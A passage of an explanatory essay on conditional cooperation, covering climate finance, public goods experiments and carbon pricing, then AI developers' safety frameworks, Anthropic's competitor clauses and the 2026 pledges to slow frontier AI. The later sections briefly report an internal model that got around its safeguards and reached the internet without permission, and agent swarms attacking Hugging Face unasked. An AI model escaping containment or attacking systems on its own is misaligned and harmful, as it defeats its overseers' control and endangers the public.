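Brazil's space agency measures the clearing by satellite and publishes the figures every year, so Norway did not have to rely on promises. Norway cut its contribution sharply in 2017 after deforestation rose. By 2018 it had paid about $1.2 billion in total. It suspended payments in August 2019, when President Jair Bolsonaro abolished the committees that governed the fund. The area cleared reached about 13,000 square kilometres in 2021. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva revived the fund when he returned to the presidency in January 2023, and Norway resumed its support. By 2025 annual clearing had fallen below 6,000 square kilometres.

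The payments probably did not cause much of the restraint. Deforestation had already fallen by more than half between 2004 and 2008, before Norway paid anything, largely because Brazil had improved its policing and created new protected areas. Later, the prospect of losing the money did not deter Bolsonaro. The arrangement was useful because it limited how much either side could lose. Axelrod's advice for arms control was to break a large bargain into small stages. Norway and Brazil did this by having Norway pay as results came in, so Norway never had to pay in advance for a promise that a later president might break.

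Ecuador could have tried something similar by charging about $280 million for each year without drilling. Donors would have risked only one year's payment at a time. Ecuador would have carried the risk that donors would stop paying, but it could then have drilled.

Payment by results can still go wrong if the buyer is slow to pay. In 2010 Norway made Indonesia a comparable offer of up to $1 billion. Indonesia ended the agreement in 2021 because Norway had not yet paid $56 million for an emissions reduction that both governments had accepted. They signed a new agreement the following year, and Norway then paid.

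### Fair shares and excuses

Pauw and his co-authors write in Devpolicy's *Conditions and risks attached* (2019) that finance conditions can be a "foothold for equity" if they help increase support for countries that have contributed little to global emissions. The conditions could also prove to be the Paris Agreement's "Achilles heel" if rich countries lack the political will to pay.

A country like Ethiopia has a strong fairness case for making its pledge conditional on finance. It did very little to cause climate change, it has urgent uses for its own money, and its government and businesses pay much higher interest than European ones on loans to build wind farms. If the Paris Agreement had ruled out conditions, Ethiopia would probably have promised very little, or promised a lot and failed. A conditional target at least shows donors what they could get for their money. Refusing to act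 until someone pays is also easier to defend for a country that cannot afford to act than it was for the EU, which could.

Nobody can say when such a promise has been broken. Suppose Ethiopia received $150 billion of the $252.8 billion its pledge depends on, and brought emissions down only to 300 million tonnes. It could say that donors had not met its condition. Each donor could reply that it had never promised Ethiopia anything specific, and that rich countries as a group had met their global goal. All of these statements could be true. This vagueness suits both governments that don't want to cut emissions and donors that don't want to pay.

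Fairness is a good reason for rich countries to provide the money, but not for leaving the conditions vague. Poorer countries would probably gain from stating them more exactly, because they could then show more easily which donors had broken their promises. Setting exact conditions takes staff and data that some of their ministries lack, as well as donors willing to commit publicly to specific sums. The coal partnerships made some progress by attaching named countries and amounts to a particular task, so when the United States pulled out, South Africa could see who had withdrawn and how much money it had lost.

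## Experiments and models on conditional offers

Researchers cannot tell from history whether a conditional offer produces more cooperation than an unconditional one, because they cannot rerun the Copenhagen summit with an unconditional European target. They have instead tried to find out with mathematical models, surveys and small games played for money, in which they can change the offer and keep everything else the same.

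### Matching the lowest pledge

Suppose four players each have 10 units of money and can put any amount of it into a common pot. Each unit in the pot returns 0.4 to every player, including those who gave nothing. A player who gives one unit when no one else gives gets back 0.4 and loses 0.6, although the group receives 1.6. Economists call this a public goods game, and it is a prisoner's dilemma with several players. The table shows the results if some players give everything and the others give nothing.

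| Players who give all 10 units | Each giver ends with | Each of the others ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 | 22 |
| 4 | 16 | – |

A player ends up 6 units richer by keeping the money, whatever the others do. Selfish players therefore give nothing and end with 10 each, when they could all have had 16.

Now suppose that each player names a pledge, and a referee makes everyone give the amount of the lowest one. *Global Carbon Pricing* (Cramton, MacKay and colleagues, 2017) uses a ten-player game with this rule to introduce its ideas about climate treaties. With four players, each player gives 1 more and gets back 1.6 for every unit added to the lowest pledge. Pledging 10 is safe because nobody has to give more than anyone else, and a lower pledge can only reduce everyone's return. Even selfish players should therefore pledge 10, and they end with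 16 each.

The rule's weakness is that one player who pledges zero reduces everyone's contribution to zero. The group could avoid this by going ahead with only three givers, who would still get back 1.2 for each unit they gave. But the fourth player could then stay out and collect 22 instead of 16.

Under the three-giver rule, a player gains by joining only if exactly two others join, in which case the player's total rises from 10 to 12. If all three others join, the player gets 6 more by staying out. A selfish player should therefore join only if it is at least three times as likely that exactly two others will join as that all three will. If the players cannot coordinate and all follow the same strategy, they reach an equilibrium when each joins half the time, and at least three then join in only 5 cases out of 16. Requiring everyone to join removes the temptation to stay out, but it gives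 each player a veto.

### How many people match what others give

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) ran a game with the same return of 0.4 and no referee. They recruited 44 students in Zurich, put them in groups of four and gave each 20 tokens. Every student filled in a table of how much they would give for each possible average gift by the other three. A die then selected one member of each group whose table would count, so the answers could cost real money. The students played only once, so they had no reputation to protect.

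Half of the 44 students gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen, or about 30 per cent, gave nothing, whatever the others gave. Another six gave more as the others' gifts rose to about 10 tokens, then less as those gifts rose further. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns. Four students exactly matched the others at every level, but most of those who gave conditionally gave somewhat less than the others did.

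This could explain why giving declines in almost all repeated public goods experiments, as Fischbacher and colleagues tentatively suggested. For example, a group might have three people who match perfectly and one who never gives. The three start by giving 10 tokens each, and in each later round they give the average of what the other three members gave in the round before. Their gifts fall to 6.7, then 4.4, 3.0 and 2.0. Gifts would fall faster if the three gave a bit less than the average. One free rider can therefore make cooperation collapse among people who are willing to cooperate.

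The lowest-pledge rule would stop this decline by giving the selfish player a reason to pledge. But it requires someone with the power to collect the contributions, and the Zurich students' tables were binding only because the experimenters carried them out.

### Testing the lowest-pledge rule

In *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) compared three ways of negotiating. Their 212 participants played five times in groups of four, with new partners each time. Members of a group had different amounts of money and benefited differently from the common project, and anyone could decline to negotiate. In the main version, the experimenters enforced any commitments participants made. The table gives commitments and contributions as a share of what would have been best for the group.

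| What the players negotiated | Average commitment | Average contribution | Share who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player's own pledge | 40% | 45% | 83% |
| A separate amount for each player, which all had to accept | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| One minimum for everyone, set by the lowest proposal | 73% | 83% | 82% |

The first method resembles the Paris Agreement, and the second resembles the early negotiations for the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997. When players agreed on tailored amounts, their commitments averaged 87 per cent of the best level, but only 43 per cent of the negotiations produced an agreement. Many deals were possible, and each player preferred one in which the others paid more. The common minimum protected players from exploitation and left them only one number to settle.

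Players stayed out less often than the theory of selfish behaviour suggests. However, the groups had only four members. If each member joined with a probability of 82 per cent, independently of the others, everyone would join 45 per cent of the time in a group of four, but only 14 per cent of the time in a group of ten.

Schmidt and Ockenfels report that the common minimum also produced the most cooperation when promises were not enforced, although enforcement helped it more than it helped the other methods. This is encouraging for real negotiations, where enforcement is usually weak. But the players risked modest sums in a single session, while a government that keeps an unenforced promise may have to justify the sacrifice to voters for years.

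### Promises from a leader

The EU's offer of a 30 per cent cut was a promise by one party to a group, with no referee. Helland, Hovi and Sælen (2018), in *Climate leadership by conditional commitments*, studied this situation with groups of one leader and three followers. They found that a conditional promise could draw larger contributions from followers if it was credible and keeping it would substantially affect the followers' welfare. Each factor had a statistically significant effect only when the leader did not gain disproportionately from the group's efforts.

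By these standards the EU's offer was poor, because Poland's opposition made it less credible and the extra cut was small in global terms. The experiment gives some reason to think a better offer might have achieved more, although it is easier for three students to respond to a leader than for a hundred governments to do so.

A leader can also go first, without setting conditions. Cramton and colleagues report that in laboratory studies this can increase cooperation, but typically only slightly, particularly when the players differ from one another. Hovi's *Leading by Example Versus Leading by Conditional Commitment* also says that earlier research found benefits from both kinds of leadership, and describes an experiment to compare them. Groups of four play 16 rounds. In one version, the leader contributes before the followers. In another, the leader first commits to two amounts, one to give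 if the followers contribute at least half their money on average and one to give if they do not. A computer then carries out whichever promise applies. No government can bind itself in this way, so the comparison probably favours conditional promises.

Letting people revise their pledges after seeing what others offer may also help. Cramton and colleagues predicted that this procedure, which the Paris Agreement uses, would reduce ambition over time as countries noticed others free-riding. But in *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, Lippert and Tremewan (2021) found that a simplified version increased efficiency in every setting they tried. They suggest that the procedure lets conditional cooperators find out, without risk, how cooperative their partners are.

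### Giving only if enough others give

*The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) introduces a scheme in which each player states the smallest number of givers, counting themselves, at which they are willing to give. In the four-player example, asking for at least three givers is safe because three givers end with 12 each, but asking for only two is not, because two givers end with 8 each.

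Suppose two of four players will give only if at least three players give, and the other two will give only if all four do. If all four give, every condition holds, so the scheme makes them all give. If one of the players who requires four givers refuses to give at all, the other one drops out too. The remaining two players need a third giver, so nobody gives.

The scheme considers everyone's conditions at once. No one did this for the climate pledges of 2010, when the EU and Australia were in effect waiting for each other. If the conditions had been precise, a referee could have worked out whether some set of deeper cuts satisfied everyone, but they were too vague, and the parties had not agreed to appoint a referee.

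Reischmann and Oechssler prove that if players use only safe messages, and change them when that would raise their payoff, the game can settle only on Pareto efficient outcomes, where no player could gain without another losing. Such outcomes can still include a free rider. When three players give and the fourth, who gives nothing, ends up with 22, the only way to help the three is to make the fourth give too, which lowers that player's payoff by 6.

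Participants in the laboratory experiment for *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism* had complete information, according to the paper's dataset record. Governments rarely have complete information, so each has to guess how much the others value an agreement, and each may gain by understating its own interest.

Gürdal, Gürerk and colleagues (2022) also found that conditional commitments can increase contributions to a common pot. Their players made these commitments through a mediator, and no such mediator exists for climate pledges or nuclear tests.

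### When nobody knows how much is enough

A group can avoid some disasters by doing enough to stay on the safe side of a threshold. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Students in groups of ten could make pledges and then contribute, and everyone lost money if the group's total fell short of a threshold. Most groups reached the threshold when they knew where it was. Uncertainty about how much they would lose made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the threshold was.

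A known threshold gives each player a strong reason to contribute. If the threshold is 150 units and the pledges add up to exactly 150, a player who withholds one unit causes the disaster. If the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 with equal probability, withholding a unit raises the risk by only one percentage point, so a selfish player may find it worthwhile to withhold. In a second experiment, published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range of possible thresholds and found that cooperation recovered only when the uncertainty was small.

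Players who know the threshold also know what to ask of one another. Without a known threshold, a government that offers to act if others do "enough" cannot say how much that is, and it can always believe its own share would not have mattered.

### What voters think of conditions

In a democracy, a threat to stop cutting emissions is more credible if voters support it. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, found that few do. They analysed a 2009 survey of the United States and 12 European countries, in which an average of 79 per cent wanted to do as much as possible against climate change even if others did less, rather than only as much as others did. The lowest share was 61 per cent, in Turkey. In a World Bank poll of 16 countries, most of them developing, 86 per cent wanted their country to act with or without a global agreement, and 8 per cent wanted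 it to act only if others did.

They also asked 708 Americans, recruited online, how the United States should respond to five scenarios, from a large increase in other countries' use of fossil fuels to a large decrease. They scored the answers from −100 for a large American increase to 100 for a large cut. The average was 53 if other countries changed nothing, 64 if they made small cuts and over 70 if they made large ones. The average did not fall if other countries burned more. Some respondents wanted to retaliate, but about as many wanted to make up for the extra pollution. The sample leaned Democratic, but Republicans and independents showed much the same pattern.

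These respondents look much less conditional than the Zurich students, probably because the students were spending their own money. Tingley and Tomz checked whether people supported climate action because they thought it would be free. They found at least as much unconditional support among those who expected higher energy prices, though expecting higher prices is easier than paying them.

*Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports three experiments on foreign governments' conditional offers, which neither survey asked about. More than 10,000 people in ten countries, including the United States, China, India and Brazil, took part in the week before the 2021 Glasgow climate summit.

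In the first experiment, researchers asked people how much their own country should cut emissions by 2030. They later described a foreign country's pledge, set in relation to each person's answer, and asked again. Someone who had said 30 per cent might read about an unconditional cut of 40 per cent, or about a cut of 30 per cent plus another 10 points if others agreed to the same. Only an unconditional pledge above their own figure led people to want a larger cut at home, and the increase was slight. When the pledge equalled their own figure, people wanted smaller cuts if its last ten points were conditional than if the whole pledge was unconditional.

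In the second experiment, people chose which of two imaginary developing countries should get climate aid first. A country lost support when the last ten points of its pledge depended on aid, unless it also promised a large unconditional cut. Pledges such as Ethiopia's, with a small unconditional part and a large conditional one, may therefore put off voters in the countries that would pay. This inference is fairly cautious, because the conditional part in the experiment was never more than ten points.

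The third experiment tested support for pledges by respondents' own country. Respondents generally preferred unconditional cuts up to about 30 per cent, the amount the survey described as necessary. For more ambitious pledges, making the last ten percentage points of the cut conditional increased support by about 5 percentage points. A condition may help a government persuade its own voters to accept a deep cut without persuading anyone abroad. The experiments measured only public opinion, so ministers and negotiators might still respond to conditional offers.

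Two studies from 2025 suggest that governments and the public respond to what other countries do. *They reduce, we reduce* (Fairbrother, Tam and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 4,000 people in China, India, Japan and the United States, and found that those who believed other countries were making an effort were more supportive of climate policies at home. But people who already support climate policies may be more inclined to believe that other countries are making an effort. *From Gridlock to Ratchet* (Rowan, 2025) compared countries' targets and found that countries strengthened theirs more for the Glasgow summit if their closest political partners had submitted strong ones under the Paris Agreement. Political partners may have had other reasons to move together, but the timing is consistent with their responding to each other. The partners had already set their targets, which is closer to leading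 by example than to offering a deal.

### A common carbon price

In 2015, shortly before the Paris summit, the engineer David MacKay and the economists Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft published a proposal for building "I will if you will" into a climate treaty (reprinted in Cramton and colleagues). Each country would commit to charging, on average, at least an agreed global price for its carbon emissions if the others did the same. Countries would set the price by a vote that required a large majority, and those willing to accept it would join the treaty.

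A government could use a tax, tradable permits or a mixture, and would keep the revenue, which it could use to cut taxes on employment, for example. The main attraction for negotiators is that a price is a single number. The Kyoto negotiators considered at least ten formulas for sharing out emission cuts and could not agree on any, so each country chose its own figure. The figures ranged from a cut of 8 per cent to an increase of 10 per cent. A price also avoids disputes over base years.

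However, it would be harder to measure than it looks, because a government could introduce a carbon tax while quietly cutting its other fuel taxes. In his chapter of the same book, Ian Parry, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, lists this among the details to settle. Two other contributors, Christian Gollier and Jean Tirole, favour an international system of tradable permits because they think it would be easier to monitor.

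Parry also points out that many countries would benefit from a substantial carbon price even if no other country adopted one, because burning less coal cleans the air and saves lives. If so, governments do not need to wait for each other before introducing that part of the price. A condition is useful only for any part of the price beyond what serves a country's own interest.

A single price would also suit some countries much better than others, which is the reason for side payments. Suppose the fourth player in the worked example gets only 0.2 from each unit in the pot. When all four give a unit, that player receives 0.8 and loses 0.2, so they will pledge zero. The other three each gain 0.6. If each of them pays the fourth player 0.1, the fourth gains 0.1 and the others still gain 0.5 each. But a player who gets 0.4 could claim to get 0.2 and collect the payment too. To prevent this, the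 referee would need to know what the agreement is worth to each player, and no one knows this about countries.

MacKay and his co-authors suggest a fund through which rich countries would pay poor ones in proportion to the agreed carbon price. This would give poor countries a reason to vote for a higher price, but it would also make each increase more expensive for the donors. Rich countries were late in delivering the $100 billion a year they had promised, so poor countries might reasonably want the money before they vote for a higher price.

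The proposal's designers acknowledge that it also depends on enforcement. They compare the carbon price to a speed limit, which drivers accept even though it is lower than they would choose for themselves, because it applies to everyone else too. But police enforce speed limits, while a treaty would need members who were willing to punish each other. Members could threaten to lower their own carbon prices, but the American respondents in Tingley and Tomz's study did not, on average, want to burn more fuel because others did. Respondents might prefer a penalty outside climate policy, since Tingley and Tomz found substantial support for economic sanctions against polluting countries, especially those that broke a treaty.

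Such penalties could also deter countries from refusing to join. Letting willing countries go ahead prevents one reluctant government from blocking everyone, but it also lets that government benefit without contributing, like the fourth player who keeps 22. A penalty of more than 6 would make that player better off joining. The other three would each gain 4 if the fourth joined, so a threat that worked would be worth making even if it reduced each of their payoffs by up to 4.

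## Competitor clauses in AI developers' safety frameworks

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, face much the same problem as the players in these experiments, but they have no referee to carry out their promises. Many of them have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which risks call for which safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published the first in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, eleven others have followed. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks.

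The basic promise in a framework depends on what the company's own models can do. For example, if a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the company will protect it in certain ways. Some frameworks also have a clause about competitors, which makes the promise a form of conditional restraint. Anthropic has rewritten its clause twice, and the second rewrite reversed the condition.

### From an emergency exit to a footnote

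In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on US rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Higher levels required stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for its existing safeguards. To avoid a "race to the bottom", it also committed not to treat its own models as acceptable just because other companies' models were already dangerous.

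Williams and Freund quote the policy's only withdrawal clause, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" if AI would help defend against it. One example was "a clearly bad actor" building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The clause was so narrow that an ordinary competitor with mediocre safeguards would not have triggered it.

Anthropic broadened its competitor clause in the second version of its framework, in October 2024. A footnote said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" it, without equivalent protection. In that case Anthropic would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Normal commercial competition could now meet the condition, even if the competitor was only forecast to pass the threshold.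 A nuclear test moratorium with this wording would have ended as soon as one side believed that the other was about to test.

The main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) gives little sign of a competitor clause. It opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. If Anthropic could not meet the third safety level even with stopgap measures, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights. It would also pause training on any model of similar ability until its security was good enough.

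### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic introduced its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable, but it expected later levels to be much harder. When it released version 3.0 of its framework on 24 February 2026, it explained that its thresholds had turned out to be vague (Anthropic 2026). Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because stronger models exist by the time such studies finish.

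Anthropic had also hoped that governments would step in as models became more dangerous, but the American federal government had not. Some of the safeguards Anthropic might eventually need were beyond the ability of any single company. The research institute RAND, for example, has described security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's main argument, in the current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic concedes that this has not yet happened, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

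Anthropic claims that a developer that holds back alone could hurt everyone, not mainly itself as in the prisoner's dilemma. Whether that is true depends on whether a pause removes more risk from the paused company's own models than it adds by leaving less careful companies in front, and nobody can judge that with much confidence. The argument is strongest for a developer that is much more careful than its rivals, and every developer is tempted to believe that it is the careful one. If they all reason this way, none of them pauses, even if all of them would have preferred a general pause.

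Version 3.0 therefore separated what Anthropic would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic would keep its level 3 protections, publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and maintain a public list of safety goals, which it said were not hard commitments. The old policy had required, at a higher threshold, security strong enough to stop governments from stealing model weights. Version 3.0 made this a recommendation to the industry.

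### A change of default

Williams and Freund point out that a footnote already made the old policy conditional in principle. Under that policy, Anthropic started from a high level of safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. Under the rewritten policy, it starts from a lower level and adopts the stronger safeguards only if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead.

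The difference matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, which is most of the time. Under the old policy, if Anthropic could not tell whether a rival was about to cross a threshold without safeguards, it had no grounds for lowering its own, so its promise to pause stood. Under the new policy, Anthropic has no duty to delay in that situation. It can still choose to pause, and it added a sentence saying so in April 2026 after readers of version 3.0 asked for clarification. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

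### The three commitments in version 3.4

The competitor clauses now make up a short appendix, which first appeared in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The table summarises the clauses in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
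| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay anything |

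A model counts as "highly capable" here if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. This could happen if Anthropic's models were able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It could also happen if Anthropic saw or expected AI capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate it had observed without significant help from AI, provided that automation was a plausible cause and further acceleration seemed likely. Doubling the rate is a demanding standard because gains compound. If better algorithms and more computing power together normally gave a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the rate would give an 81-fold gain.

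The first commitment resembles Eisenhower's offer of August 1958, since it has both an activation condition and a withdrawal condition. Anthropic has to hold back once it is clearly ahead, and may stop holding back when the lead is gone. It therefore can't lose much more than its lead by delaying, so the promise requires fairly little sacrifice and is believable. But Anthropic would struggle to show that it was clearly ahead, because it would have to establish that no rival was close to a breakthrough, and rivals keep that sort of information secret.

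The second commitment gives every serious competitor a veto, much as the lowest-pledge rule did in the laboratory, so the condition gets harder to meet as more companies reach the frontier.

Neither commitment applies in a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic knew about this case, since its argument about competitors is about exactly such a race. But outsiders would most want somebody to slow down then. The policy requires openness instead. If Anthropic goes ahead mainly on the grounds that its models add little to the danger rivals already pose, it must publish a report that analyzes how its safeguards compare with theirs and says what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

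The third commitment is less demanding but much easier to trigger. Triggering it does not require a highly capable model, so a competitor could do so today by publishing a cheap and effective safeguard. Williams and Freund think it is a valuable addition and would like other companies to copy it.

In all three situations Anthropic decides for itself whether the evidence is good enough. It acknowledges that it will often have too little information and have to use its best judgement. It hopes that developers will make "legible demonstrations" of their safety to one another, and its own risk reports are a step towards that. But commercial secrecy makes such demonstrations harder, as became clear in the autumn of 2026.

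### The research threshold in November 2026

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold for automated research, though it was uncertain about this. The next day it told American securities regulators that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based this claim on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

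Whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold had been a close call for months. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that they had crossed it by 15 July. METR calculated that the figures in Anthropic's private report implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, when the threshold is 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by then.

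It is unclear whether the appendix now applies. It covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but the filing did not identify the future models or give a date, and Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Even if such a model is imminent, Anthropic must delay only if it has a clear lead or its competitors are all careful too. At the end of the month, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a halt to general releases, one of that autumn's slowdown pledges. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called the company's actions voluntary and unilateral, which suggests that it was not acting on any of the three commitments.

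The episode also showed how hard it would be for a rival to apply a similar clause to Anthropic. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them. According to Zinner, Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. That precaution is sensible, but a competitor would have needed those forecasts to know whether Anthropic was about to build a highly capable model.

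### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Some critics of version 3.0 accused Anthropic of having made its promise to pause look more binding than it was. Williams and Freund agree that the company gave that impression and failed to correct it. Other critics argued that the commitment had been stronger than the company was now suggesting. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged that the biggest change was moving away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause.

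Anthropic's own account of its old policy supports the critics. The company writes in version 3.4 that the previous policy promised safeguards "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 footnote, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The company gave up either an unconditional promise or a conditional one that it still describes as unconditional.

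In its defence, Anthropic had said from the start that it would revise the policy, and it published the change and its reasons. By its own account, it withdrew the promise before its models reached the higher levels, so it had not yet done anything the promise forbade. By comparison, the Soviet Union gave 49 hours' warning before it resumed nuclear testing in 1961.

The timing of version 3.0 was still awkward. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risk from models with harmful goals to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that it was getting harder to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the obligation. Anthropic did publish a report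 on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which probably included much of what the required case would have.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later accepted it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise and fall behind. It could keep the wording and use the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk whether or not this was true. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third because they think it better to be honest than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause.

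If that prediction was right, candour also has a practical advantage, because regulators who believe a company will stop itself may see less need for a law.

But breaking even a shaky promise has consequences. Williams and Freund accept that releasing a model in breach of Anthropic's old policy would have drawn heavy scrutiny, and that a report admitting to unacceptable risk will not draw as much. They also worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. Anthropic's honesty about what it could not promise does not explain why it promised so little else. Williams and Freund suggest it could have guaranteed minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals at fairly low cost.

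### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI included a withdrawal condition when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall danger of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

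OpenAI's trigger is better than the one in Anthropic's 2024 footnote because it depends on a public event, a release, rather than a forecast. OpenAI must also announce the change, so it could not use the clause quietly without breaking its own rules. The clause's weak point is its minimum standard. Staying somewhat safer than the least careful company requires little if that company has almost no safeguards, and OpenAI would be the judge of what was "comparable".

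In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said more vaguely that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The link to competitors was less obvious in Meta's framework of the same month. Meta considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so a rival's release could make a Meta model count as less dangerous without Meta having to invoke an exception.

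No developer is known to have publicly invoked a competitor clause to lower its safeguards. Anthropic replaced its footnote without ever announcing that it had used the clause.

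## The 2026 pledges to slow frontier AI

In the autumn of 2026, the heads of the largest American AI companies said publicly that AI capabilities were improving too fast. They proposed pacing, which means deliberately slowing that improvement without stopping it. The companies took small steps that did not depend on what rivals did, but the larger steps remained proposals that no company offered to carry out alone.

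| Date | Statement | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Anthropic will give outside evaluators the access an employee has | Unilateral |
| 12 September | Developers in democracies should agree on limits to the rate of progress | Conditional on others joining |
| 12 September | OpenAI will give evaluators the same access | Unilateral, copying Anthropic |
| 12 September | Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorse Anthropic's plan | Supportive |
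| Mid-September | OpenAI will slow down without waiting for Congress | Unilateral, with few details |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord on safety controls | Joint and voluntary |
| 30 November | Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve the next, and has delayed training | Unilateral |
| 30 November | OpenAI proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people | Supportive |

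### The summer before

Anthropic had argued since February that if one developer paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace. On that view, a useful pause requires several developers to stop together, each with some way to check on the others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows why checking is hard. Public benchmarks measure what a model can do but not how much it speeds up work on its successor, so evidence of that has to come from inside the companies.

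Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some training by early September, after incidents in which their AI agents misbehaved. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the pauses to an open letter on pacing, which both companies had endorsed within hours of its publication. But the incidents were at least as likely a cause. Lotz (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. A popular commentator, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, hoped the companies would act "proactively" next time.

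### Amodei's plan of 12 September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that summer without being asked to. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

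He thought earlier calls for a pause, in 2023, had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models were "an almost endless gold mine" of such lessons, so extra time would now be useful. He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team from outside the company ongoing access, so that the team can check whether the company follows its safety commitments and can report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately and called on governments to make others match it.
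- **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

The evaluator step is the only one Anthropic took alone, and it does not itself slow anything down. The second step also faces a legal obstacle that governments negotiating a test ban did not, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

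He also wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a significant national security risk. In November he estimated that this lead was rarely more than six to twelve months.

Suppose American developers are nine months ahead and cut their speed by a quarter, while Chinese developers continue at the old pace. The lead then shrinks by three months a year and lasts three years. If the Americans cut their speed by half, it lasts 18 months, and if they stop, it lasts nine. In each case, the Americans are nine months behind their original schedule when China catches up, so the size of the cut affects only how quickly that delay builds up.

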